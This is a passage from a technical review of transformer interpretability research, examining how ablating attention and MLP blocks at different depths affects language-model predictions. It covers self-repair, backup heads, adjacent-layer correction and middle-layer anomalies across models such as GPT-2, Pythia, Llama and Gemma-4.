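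This is good evidence for a sensitive beginning, a robust middle and an often sensitive end, but it doesn't establish the boundary between the second and third stages. Lad and colleagues place that boundary using probes and the logit lens. Their probe for word meaning classified whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but a probe shows only that the information is present, not that later layers use it.

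The evidence for the last two stages comes mostly from the weights. Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix and classified the neuron by whether it strongly raises or lowers the logits of a few tokens. Neurons that raise them became common from about the middle of the model and peaked at roughly 85% of its depth, and neurons that lower them dominated the last few layers. This calculation covers only direct effects. Running a group of late layers twice also made the model's predictions more confident, and repeating early layers did so less, which gives some further support.

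The proposal doesn't by itself explain why removing a single middle layer doesn't do serious damage, if later layers need the features that layer builds. Lad and colleagues suggest that several paths through the network contribute to the same prediction, so the model can tolerate the loss of one. They also caution that the stages overlap and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

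### Attention gathers context, MLP blocks refine the prediction

The stages may explain why the effects of attention and MLP blocks change differently with depth. Once attention blocks have brought the relevant context to the current position, later attention blocks have less to add. MLP blocks need only the vector at that position, so they can keep adjusting the prediction until the last layer.

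Several results fit this account. In Llama 3.1 70B, attention outputs shrank more than MLP outputs around the middle. Lad and colleagues found that MLP output vectors were longest in the final layers of all 16 models they measured. In Pythia-410M, stopping the MLP blocks in the upper half changed the entropy of the prediction about nine times as much as stopping the attention blocks there.

But some later attention blocks can still have large effects. In GPT-2 XL, the largest attention effect at the end of a factual prompt came from a group of layers centred about two-thirds of the way up. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, also found that late attention mattered in a 28-layer model that gives each block a learned mixture of earlier outputs. The model had to pick the value for one key from a list of keys and values. Javadov cut off particular sources from a third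 of the layers at a time and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. Cutting off older outputs from late attention blocks lowered the log-probability by 1.73, but doing the same for early or middle attention blocks hardly changed it.

Attention in late layers may therefore matter more for look-up tasks than for ordinary text. However, Javadov tested one small model with an unusual design, and changed the blocks' inputs instead of removing the blocks. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also describes a rival account of depth, in which early layers predict statistically likely tokens and later layers use context to correct those predictions. If that account is right, late attention should remain important even in ordinary text.

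The last layers are often an exception to this decline. They write almost directly into the final prediction, and few blocks remain to offset a change to their output. Their outputs also tend to be larger relative to the residual stream, and many of their neurons suppress particular tokens. Without one of these layers, unlikely tokens that it would have suppressed can remain in the prediction.

### Training a model without some MLP blocks

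The evidence so far comes mainly from altering models after training. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) instead trained models from scratch with MLP blocks in only some layers. They kept attention in every layer and widened the remaining MLP blocks so that each model had nearly as many parameters as a standard one. They placed the MLP blocks at the beginning, middle or end of the model, and varied the share of layers that had one.

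Putting the MLP blocks in the middle 70% of the layers beat the standard layout at every size. The table gives the average relative improvement in benchmark scores and perplexity, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 51% would count as 2%:

| Model | Middle 70% | Best layout tested |
|---|---|---|
| 285 million parameters, 12 layers | +3.78% | +4.72% (last 90%) |
| 570 million parameters, 24 layers | +1.81% | +1.81% (middle 70%) |
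| 570 million parameters, 40 layers | +3.36% | +3.41% (first 90%) |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 40 layers | +1.29% | +1.29% (middle 70%) |

For the largest model, Ikeda and colleagues also tried putting MLP blocks in only the first 70% or the last 70% of layers, which beat the standard layout by 0.69% and 0.52%. Concentrating the MLP parameters in fewer layers therefore helped wherever they were placed, and the choice of position added only about 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. But models with MLP blocks in only 10% to 30% of their layers usually did worse than the standard layout.

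Ikeda and colleagues also calculated an importance score for the MLP block in each layer, and the middle layers scored highest. But the method is biased towards the middle layers, because it averages the results of all the layouts in which a layer had no MLP block. A layer at the very centre has no MLP block only in layouts where at most about half of the layers have one, and those layouts tended to do badly. The first layer's average also includes layouts that kept 70% or 90% of the MLP blocks, which tended to do well.

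The results seem to contradict the evidence that early MLP blocks are indispensable. In a trained GPT-2 Small, replacing only the first MLP block's output with its average was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name. But the 40-layer models with MLP blocks only in the middle 70% of layers had none in the first six layers, and they did better than standard models.

The two experiments test different things, as with the text retrievers trained after removal. The other blocks of a finished model were trained alongside the missing one and may depend on it, but a model trained without it can learn another way to do the same work. For example, if the first MLP block is missing from the start, later layers can learn to use the original embeddings, or a later MLP block can transform them. A block may therefore be essential to a finished model even if a model trained without it would have done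 just as well. A late block may also do little in a finished Pre-LN model but still be worth having in a model with a different design.

### Which predictions would separate the explanations?

The explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The stream grows | Attention and MLP blocks weaken gradually and by similar amounts, and limiting growth during training strengthens the late ones |
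| Weight decay keeps late outputs short | Training the same model without weight decay strengthens late blocks |
| Few layers remain above | Total effects fall with depth, but effects on the next few layers do not |
| Attention has already gathered the context | Attention weakens more than MLP blocks, except on tasks that require a late look-up |

Growth of the residual stream alone doesn't easily explain why the relative size of the outputs in Llama 3.1 70B fell sharply near the middle, or why it fell most for attention. The explanation based on gathered context predicts the difference between attention and MLP blocks, but it doesn't explain why moving the normalisation step reversed the trend across layers in the models trained by Sun and colleagues.

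A more decisive experiment would train models that differ only in how they limit the growth of the residual stream, and ablate attention and MLP blocks separately at every layer. It would measure the effects on current and future tokens, for both ordinary text and look-up tasks. If limiting growth strengthened both kinds of late block equally, the growing length of the stream would be the main cause. If late attention stayed weak on ordinary text but not on look-up tasks, the better explanation would be that earlier layers had already brought in the context. The layer-removal tests by Sun and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and *SiameseNorm* can't distinguish these explanations, because they removed or skipped whole layers.

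## Can a block matter even if removing it changes little?

It can, because removing a block may change later blocks' outputs in ways that partly make up for its absence. In the earlier example, the logit is $e + a + m$, with $e = 1$ from the embedding, $a = 2$ from an attention block and $m = 3 - 0.5a$ from a later MLP block. Removing the attention block directly lowers the logit by 2, but $m$ rises by 1, so the logit falls only from 5 to 4. Researchers call this self-repair, although the name suits some cases better than others.

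### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token of each prompt, they measured each block's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token, and how much that logit changed after resample ablation of the block.

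For most prompts and layers, removing a block changed the model's output by less than the block's direct contribution. If later blocks had only passed on the effect of the removal, the change would have been at least as large as that contribution. The two measures were only weakly related except in the late layers.

To find out which blocks made up the difference, McGrath and colleagues ablated one block and measured the direct contribution of every later block again. The sum of the changes is the compensatory effect:

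$$\text{CE} = \sum_{\text{later blocks}} (\text{DE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{DE}_{\text{intact}})$$

In the opening example, the only later block's contribution rises from 2 to 3, so the compensatory effect is 1. In one real case, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute more, while the contributions of the other attention blocks hardly changed.

Ablating early attention blocks had a large total effect but almost no direct effect. The last few blocks had only direct effects, because few later blocks remained to respond. In the layers between, a larger direct effect came with a larger compensatory effect. This relationship was strongest at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

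The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, and the slope of the line measures how complete it was. The slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so compensation at those layers was only partial. It was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a block there that directly contributes 2 points to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.6.

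The source of the response also shifted with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, later attention blocks supplied much of the response. By layer 22, the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLP blocks.

These results make the pruning evidence harder to interpret. If removing several attention blocks barely reduces a model's performance, the model can evidently work without them, but they may still have contributed a good deal to its output before they were removed.

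### Taking over or ceasing to suppress

The formula $m = 3 - 0.5a$ fits two different mechanisms. The MLP block could be a backup that contributes more when attention contributes less, or a suppressor that normally cancels half of attention's contribution and has nothing to cancel once attention is removed.

Suppose the attention block contributes $a = 2$ in the ordinary run and $a = 0$ after its removal. A backup with $m = 1 - 0.5a$ contributes 0 in the ordinary run and 1 after the removal. A suppressor with $m = -0.5a$ contributes −1 in the ordinary run and 0 after the removal. In both cases the attention block has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of only 1, so a researcher can't distinguish the two mechanisms from these effects but can do so from the sign of $m$ in the intact model.

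Many of the late MLP blocks that McGrath and colleagues studied lowered the logit of the model's top token, an effect they call erasure. These blocks lowered the logit less after the researchers ablated an attention block that had promoted the token. The researchers don't know what erasure is for, though they ask whether it recalibrates the prediction.

If a suppressor always cancels half of the attention block's 2 points, attention adds a net 1 point, and the total effect of 1 measures its contribution fairly. If a backup instead compensates only when attention is removed, attention adds 2 points in the ordinary run, and the total effect understates its contribution.

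### Normalisation and a few neurons

Ablating a whole block is a drastic change, so *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablates single attention heads instead. It uses ordinary text rather than factual prompts, and defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

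They found it in many later heads across several model families, and in Pythia-1B even in last-layer heads. Pythia runs attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so no block comes after those heads, and only the final normalisation can change in response.

Normalisation can repair damage because an ablated head usually leaves the residual stream shorter. A head that promotes the right token tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, and its replacement from unrelated text doesn't. Dividing by a smaller number then enlarges every other contribution. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no other block changes its output,

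$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss and the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda measured the normalisation divisor for one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. They therefore recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the divisors.

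Across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because dividing by a small direct effect gives extreme values. They treat the 30% as rough evidence that the mechanism matters. Normalisation mattered far less in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), where it explained at most 4.5% of the response checked. This may be partly because the experiments replaced a neuron's value with one from a matched prompt, which need not reduce the residual stream's norm as deleting a value often does.

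Neurons in later MLP blocks also contributed to the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP block of Pythia-160M. On each token, the neuron that repaired most was usually one that had lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The MLP block as a whole often raised that logit strongly on the same tokens, so a block can raise the correct token's logit overall while some of its neurons lower it.

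The last MLP block in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the one that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The main repairing neurons vary from token to token. For the head studied in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last MLP block make small changes that mostly cancel out.

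The amount of repair can vary widely between tokens, even for the same head, and much of this variation is lost in averages. There may be almost no repair on one token, while on another the logit rises above its original value. Some heads in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that were not clearly related to the damage from ablating them. Correcting every ablation result by a fixed percentage would therefore not work.

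### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the "self-repair" response is already present in the intact model, although the name suggests that damage triggers it. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the model's answer.

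Ahmad and colleagues then varied the signal from these neurons by degrees. At a strength $\lambda$ of 1 the neurons kept their ordinary values. At 0 they took the midpoint between their values on the two statements, and at −1 they took the value from the opposite statement. A component that switches on should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise. They found something close to a straight line:

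$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is how much component $r$ supports the correct verdict. The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 later components tested, and negative for 52 of those. A negative slope means that the component supports the verdict more as the main signal weakens. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the response at strengths left out of the fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The opening example, $m = 3 - 0.5a$, is a line of the same kind.

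This is good evidence against a hidden switch, at least for this task. Ahmad and colleagues concede that other smooth curves might fit equally well. They also chose components whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so we can infer little about models in general from the ratio of 52 to 16.

A negative slope doesn't rule out takeover either, since a backup that is already slightly active would have one too. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that eight known backup heads together contributed 0.57 to the right name's lead in the intact model and 1.68 after the three main heads were removed. On the same task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they tested followed their line, all with negative slopes. These heads may well respond gradually and still take over part of the work.

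It is unclear why a model would have this spare capacity. Wang and colleagues, who first reported the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla-type model was trained without dropout and still showed the effect. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor models that can cope with the loss.

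Rushing and Nanda offer another explanation, in which several heads can do the same job and the earliest one to detect that it's needed usually does it. They support this by showing that the backup heads also copy names when given the residual stream that the main heads normally read. But some heads don't fit this explanation. For example, heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to have backups.

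### Adjacent layers that reverse each other

Suppression also occurs outside late MLP blocks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the two additions tended to point in partly opposite directions. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, and it was as low as −0.4 for some pairs of layers.

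If both layers' additions have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a net fifth of what the first one wrote. The rest of its output goes in other directions. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average. The cancellation was strongest in the first two thirds of each model, which fits the mostly negative cosines that Csordás and colleagues found in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B.

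A negative cosine could arise without one layer responding to the other, for instance if both depended on something earlier. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2 before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition to the original contribution grew almost linearly with the factor, so the next layer does respond to what the previous one wrote. When the factor was 0, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote in the *same* direction as the missing contribution, which looks like takeover. Patrawala and colleagues caution that this may be a separate mechanism, since a factor of 0 puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

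The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer by a linear map and checked how it affects the main directions in the previous layer's output. The map almost completely cancelled some directions and strengthened others by about half. For example, if a layer adds (4, 2), the next might add (−4, 1), for a total of (0, 3).

They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next could use the context to remove the wrong ones. They haven't tested this directly, but it fits their finding that corrections become more frequent later in a text, where more context is available.

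MLP blocks seem to make most of the corrections. Their outputs tended to oppose both the previous layer's MLP output and the attention output just before them, while attention outputs tended to reinforce one another. Attention may still help determine what needs correcting by bringing in context.

Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, and they point out that both designs include dropout after the attention and MLP blocks. Dropout is a plausible explanation, because a layer can't reliably correct the previous layer's output if training randomly deletes parts of either layer's output. However, they didn't train matched models with and without dropout. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

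This correction differs from self-repair because it happens in every ordinary run, with no ablation. Self-repair can also occur without it, as in GPT-2 Small, which has backup heads but no systematic correction between adjacent layers. Correction also involves the next layer, while the attention block that responded to the removal of layer 18 in the Chinchilla-type model was two layers later.

An ablation can still make a layer look unimportant when the next layer corrects its output. If a layer writes 5 units in some direction and the next layer removes 1, later layers have 4 to use. With the first layer removed, the next layer has nothing to correct, so later layers lose 4 units rather than 5.

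A different kind of cancellation occurs in GPT-2. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) estimated how much each word of the context contributes to a token's vector. MLP blocks changed these proportions, but the steps that followed undid much of the change. In most layers, the vector already in the residual stream was more than twice as long as the MLP output, so adding the two diluted the MLP's effect. The next normalisation step then tended to shrink the few coordinates in which the MLP output was largest. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't measure predictions, so the result may not carry over to logits.

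### Why removing more can reverse an effect

In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) found that one removal caused an error and removing more caused the opposite error. Khemais trained small transformers to look up values in a list of keys and values. Each query is either plain, giving the key itself, or coded, giving a substitute that the model must first decode, and a marker indicates which kind it is.

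In one of five networks, Khemais removed the part of an attention head's output that differed between the two kinds of query. The network then decoded 93% of plain queries as if they were coded, but still answered 96.3% of coded queries correctly. When Khemais also removed the corresponding part of the same layer's MLP output, the network answered 99.7% of plain queries correctly and treated 97.7% of coded ones as plain.

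Simple addition can produce such a reversal. Suppose the model reads a query literally when a score is positive and decodes it when the score is negative. The attention head adds 2 to the score on plain queries and 0 on coded ones, the MLP block always subtracts 2, and the rest of the model adds 1.

| Removed | Plain query | Coded query |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, correct | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, correct |
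| Attention | 1 − 2 = −1, wrong | 1 − 2 = −1, correct |
| Attention and MLP | 1, correct | 1, wrong |

Without attention, nothing offsets the MLP block's constant push towards decoding. Removing the MLP block as well removes that push, so the model reads everything literally. Neither block reacts to the other here. Measurements on the trained network suggest the same cause. Averaged over the two kinds of query, removing both blocks lowered the score by 6.3 points, more than the intact network's average score of 4.2.

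Real MLP blocks also react when the attention output below them changes. Khemais gives the resulting error in the additive prediction as

$$\Delta(x) = (I - Q)\,[\,g(r - \eta) - g(r)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the stream after attention, $\eta$ is the part of the head's output that the ablation removes, and $g$ is the MLP block together with its normalisation. $Q$ selects the part of the MLP output that the ablation removes. The bracket is the change in the MLP output when $\eta$ is removed from its input, and $I - Q$ keeps the part of that change that the ablation doesn't remove. The error is zero if the ablation applies only to the MLP block, because $\eta$ is then zero, but it generally isn't zero if the ablation applies to the head.

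Over 39 combinations of removed components, additive predictions were less accurate where this kind of interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). In the first 14 combinations, a sharp threshold seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones, but it failed on the other 25. The formula covers a head and the MLP block in the same layer, and Khemais leaves interactions across many layers to other work.

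The theory also shows how a model can appear to repair itself even when no other component changes in response to an ablation. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to a score of −1, and each would contribute 1 on a contrasting input. Patching one of them from that input raises the score to 0.5 and flips the decision. Ablating one raises it only to −0.5, so the decision stands. The component seems decisive under patching but not under ablation because patching replaces its contribution with an opposing one, while ablation only removes it.

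### Measuring compensation

A researcher can measure compensation by freezing a later block or by removing both blocks together. Freezing means ablating the first block while holding the later one at its output from the intact run. Whatever the answer loses because of the freeze is what the later block's response had restored. The table applies both tests to the backup and the suppressor from earlier, with $e = 1$ and $a = 2$:

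| Change | Logit with a backup, $m = 1 - 0.5a$ | Logit with a suppressor, $m = -0.5a$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| Remove $a$ | 2 | 1 |
| Remove $a$, freeze $m$ | 1 | 0 |
| Remove $m$ | 3 | 3 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 |

Freezing lowers the logit by 1 more point in both columns, so it correctly measures a response of 1. Joint removal also gives 1, because in each case removing both blocks lowers the logit by 1 more than the sum of the separate removals. With the backup, the separate removals lower the logit by 1 and 0, and removing both lowers it by 2. With the suppressor, one removal lowers the logit by 1 and the other raises it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 1. Removing $m$ alone distinguishes the two cases, because it changes nothing if $m$ is a dormant backup and improves the answer if $m$ is a suppressor.

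*Conditional Co-Ablation* used freezing on the name task in GPT-2 Small. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the eight known backups as well lowered it by a further 0.57. The paper also introduces a method that looks for heads whose ablation does more damage once the main heads are missing. Freezing the eight heads picked by this method instead lowered the lead by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the results varied so much that this figure is hard to distinguish from zero.

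Normalisation needs a separate control because its divisor changes even when every later block is frozen. In the same experiment, about 80% of the increase in the backups' measured effect remained when the divisors were fixed as well, so most of their response was not caused by rescaling.

Joint removal is harder to interpret when it raises the loss by less than the separate removals do in total. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some of its layers twice, and removed what individual layers added on the second pass. For layers 7, 8 and 9, the separate removals raised the loss by a total of 0.0247 per token, but removing all three contributions together raised it by only 0.0081. For layers 7, 11 and 15, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.0163 and 0.0165.

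Neighbouring layers that need one another's output, like the components of an AND gate, could produce such a gap. But the gap doesn't rule out compensation, because the shared damage could outweigh any compensation for each single removal. Freezing the layers above can reveal compensation that wouldn't show up in a comparison of joint and separate losses.

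## Why do some middle layers depart from the trend?

Middle layers depart from the trend for different reasons. In the clearest case, a late-middle MLP block in GPT-2 Small has a large effect because it does most of the computation for a step the task requires. Other departures appear only at certain kinds of token, and some bumps in published traces may be noise.

### Two bumps in the GPT-2 XL traces

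The write-up of the informal GPT-2 XL experiment described earlier also points out two oddities in the traces by Meng and colleagues. One is a small MLP bump near layer 30 in the severed comparison, where a clean state is inserted at the subject's last token while the later MLP blocks at that token stay frozen. The other is a set of bumps near layer 8 in the curves for restored attention outputs. The write-up could not rule out noise as the cause of the MLP bump.

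The published intervals don't settle why some middle layers depart from the trend. Meng and colleagues give 95% intervals for the average effects of restored states, MLP outputs and attention outputs, and conclude that the main peaks stand out clearly. They don't describe intervals for the severed comparison, so the bump near layer 30 has no stated margin of error.

The attention curves have 95% intervals, but each interval covers only one layer. If all 48 layers had the same true effect and independent errors, about two intervals would miss that effect by chance, and the highest of the 48 averages would typically be 2.2 standard errors above it. The errors aren't independent, though, because neighbouring ten-layer windows share nine layers and every layer uses the same 1,000 prompts. Chance bumps on these curves will therefore tend to be broad and smooth, so a smooth shape is no evidence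 that a bump is real.

It is also unclear what an MLP bump near layer 30 would mean. If effects add, the gap between the ordinary and the severed curve at a given layer is the sum of what the MLP blocks above it contribute. The gap should shrink from layer to layer, and it can widen again only if some block has a negative effect on the answer. One harmful block followed by a helpful one is enough to produce a bump. For example, if blocks 29, 30 and 31 contribute 2, −1 and 1 points and no higher block contributes anything, the gap is 2 points after layer 28, 0 after layer 29, 1 after layer 30 and 0 after layer 31.

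One hypothesis links this bump to the transfer of facts to the end of the prompt. Restoring attention outputs at the end of the prompt has the largest effect in the window centred on layer 32, so MLP blocks near layer 30 could be making final changes to the subject's vector before attention transfers information from it. If so, the bump should move to lower layers for memorised English phrases, whose transfer happens at about layers 15 to 22.

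The departure could also come from averaging over different kinds of facts. Meng and colleagues show ten individual severed traces, five typical and five atypical. In one of the atypical traces, restoring the state at the subject's last token makes the answer less likely. If a minority of facts depended on MLP blocks near layer 30, the average would have a bump there even if the traces for most facts did not.

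The attention bumps near layer 8 may plausibly come from a change in where the heads attend. In the informal experiment, the last token attended fairly evenly to the whole prompt in roughly the first eight layers of GPT-2 XL, then mostly to the first token. The layers just before this switch may be the last in which many heads gather information from the whole prompt, until a later group of heads retrieves the fact. However, attention weights show only where a head reads from, and a head can read from a token without affecting the answer.

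The noise itself might be responsible instead. Some prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", begin with the subject, so the noise also corrupts the first token, which later heads use as an attention sink. Restoring attention outputs near the switch might then repair this sink without recovering any information about the Space Needle. Researchers could test this by putting a neutral word before every subject to keep the noise off the first token.

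Neither hypothesis depends on layer 8 in particular, because the value plotted there covers layers 4 to 13. The value plotted at layer 7 covers layers 3 to 12. If the layers' effects add, a rise from the layer 7 value to the layer 8 value means that layer 13 helps more than layer 3, and layer 8 can't cause the rise because both windows include it.

### A block that moves a sequence forward

The MLP block in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small (the tenth of 12 layers) is a better-understood exception. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) gave the model prompts such as a list of three people born in February, March and April, followed by a fourth person whose missing birth month should be "May". They made 1,536 prompts each for months, numerals and number words. They measured the model's output as the logit of the correct next item minus the logit of the last item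 in the prompt.

They ablated blocks with average outputs from prompts whose sequence items were random, such as "8 1 4" in place of "1 2 3". These averages keep the information that a number belongs in a certain place but remove the order. The table gives the change in the logit difference when they ablated one MLP block:

| MLP block | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −63% | −96% | −85% |
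| 3 | −3% | −18% | −9% |
| 5 | −13% | −25% | +6% |
| 8 | −25% | −43% | −41% |
| 9 | −71% | −84% | −84% |
| 10 | −33% | −42% | −33% |
| 11 | −21% | −25% | −20% |

(The main text of the paper mentions a drop of more than 90% for block 9, which doesn't match these figures.)

The large effect of block 0 fits its role in replacing the token embeddings. Block 9 is the exception to the trend. Ablating it does two to three times as much damage as ablating either neighboring block.

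The logit lens suggests that block 9 changes the top token from the last item in the prompt to the next item in the sequence. For the prompt "8 9 10 11", the top token is "11" after block 8 and "12" after block 9. Lan and colleagues found this pattern in 99.67% of the numeral prompts, 97.33% of the month prompts and 90.89% of the number-word prompts.

The exceptions include "seven" and "September", which are already the top token after block 8 when they are the right answer. In another exception, the answer is "ten", but the top token after block 9 is often the numeral "10", which a later block converts into the word. Lan and colleagues conclude that several components share the task and that block 9 isn't simply a table of next items.

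The ablation supports this more cautious reading. With MLP block 9 ablated, between 16% and 29% of the logit difference remains, so on average the model still gives the next item a higher logit than the last one. An attention head in the same layer also promotes next items. Given a numeral from 1 to 97, its output has the following numeral among its top five tokens 87% of the time. But ablating that head lowered the logit difference by only 9% for numerals, 30% for number words and 44% for months, less than ablating the MLP block did in each case.

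The bump depends as much on the task as on the layer. Wang and colleagues studied the name task in the same model, also replacing outputs with their averages and measuring a logit difference, and found that no single MLP block after the first had much effect. Choosing between "Mary" and "John" doesn't require counting, so block 9 contributes little. It's also not clear that the bump occurs in other models. In Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues found attention heads with similar roles, but most of the MLP blocks were necessary for continuing a sequence.

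### Image tokens and text tokens in Gemma-4

Gemma-4-12B is a 48-layer model that reads images as well as text. It turns small patches of an image into vectors and processes them as tokens alongside the words. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, asked the model to give the position of a marked liver lesion in CT images, and measured the loss on the correct answer. Over 80 examples, the intact model's loss averaged 0.653. Lee then zeroed the MLP outputs of three neighbouring layers at a time, at one kind of token only:

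| MLP blocks zeroed | Tokens affected | Change in loss | Examples that got worse, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | image | +0.621 | 80 |
| 10–12 | image | +0.082 | 58 |
| 13–15 | image | +0.011 | 38 |
| 16–18 | image | +0.026 | 41 |
| 19–21 | image | +0.044 | 49 |
| 22–24 | image | +0.040 | 43 |
| 28–30 | image | −0.045 | 23 |
| 40–42 | image | +0.377 | 80 |
| 19–21 | text | +0.678 | 80 |

Zeroing blocks at image tokens raises the loss less across a wide range of middle layers than in early or late ones. But for blocks 19 to 21, zeroing raised the loss about 15 times as much at text tokens as at image tokens, even though most tokens in Lee's CT prompts come from images. Zeroing these blocks at every token raised the loss by 0.696, but that figure alone would hide the difference between text and image tokens. Lee tested no other layers at text tokens, so the results don't show whether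 blocks 19 to 21 are unusually important there.

The small improvement from removing blocks 28 to 30 is probably not due to chance. If the ablation were equally likely to help or hurt each example, a split as uneven as 23 to 57 would occur less than 0.1% of the time. The small harm from removing blocks 19 to 21 is less certain, since a split as uneven as 49 to 31 would occur about 6% of the time. Both calculations apply only to this task, and Lee cautions that blocks that seem dispensable for it may be useful for others.

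Zeroing block 20 alone at image tokens lowered the loss by 0.058, while zeroing block 19 or block 21 alone changed it by at most 0.003. These changes add up to a decrease of 0.057, but zeroing all three blocks together raised the loss by 0.044. The three blocks therefore interact, perhaps because one can make up for the removal of another. A sweep in steps of three layers would not have shown that the model does better on this task without block 20.

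The damage from removing blocks 40 to 42 is also surprising because it implies that attention in the last seven layers must still draw on the image tokens. An MLP output at an image token can reach the answer only if a later attention block reads it. On maths problems in Llama 3.1 70B, most late layers had almost no effect on future tokens. Late attention may remain important here because finding coordinates in an image is a kind of look-up. But Lee only replaced the outputs with zeros, so the damage might instead come from a missing constant in the image vectors. Repeating the test with average outputs would help separate the two explanations.

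Blocks 19 to 21 stand out much more in gradients, which measure how the loss responds to tiny changes inside the model. Lee passed gradients backward from layer 21 to layer 11 on five image prompts. The gradients grew by a median factor of 21 and a maximum of 206. When Lee stopped gradients from passing through the MLP blocks of layers 19 to 21 at image tokens, the median factor fell to 6.8. In the most extreme prompt, a single dark patch away from the lesion accounted for 54% of the squared length of the gradient that reached layer 11.

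Yet removing the same blocks at the same tokens hardly affected the loss. Both results can hold because a function can be steep without ever being large. For example, $0.01\sin(1000x)$ has a slope of up to 10 but never rises above 0.01. A depth profile based on gradients could therefore peak sharply at layers where ablation has almost no effect.

### Massive activations written in several stages

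An early-middle bump can also appear because some models build their attention sink by writing the massive activation in several stages. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced these stages to the MLP blocks of layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2 7B, and of layers 0 and 5 to 7 in Pythia-410M. When they zeroed the outputs of all these blocks at the first token, the token vectors were no longer compressed.

An ablation sweep of Pythia-410M might therefore show MLP peaks at layer 0 and around layers 5 to 7. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues didn't measure predictions, so the size of any second peak is unknown. Nishikawa and colleagues found that stopping all MLP blocks from layer 4 onward lowered the original top token's rank far more than stopping them from layer 8 onward, which leaves blocks 5 to 7 intact. This is weak evidence for a second peak, since it comes from one prompt and starting at layer 8 also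 spares block 4.

If the first token's long vector causes a peak, the peak should stay at the same layer when the prompts change, because in Pythia-410M that vector becomes very long at layer 5 whatever the input. The peak should also disappear if researchers ablate the blocks at every token except the first.

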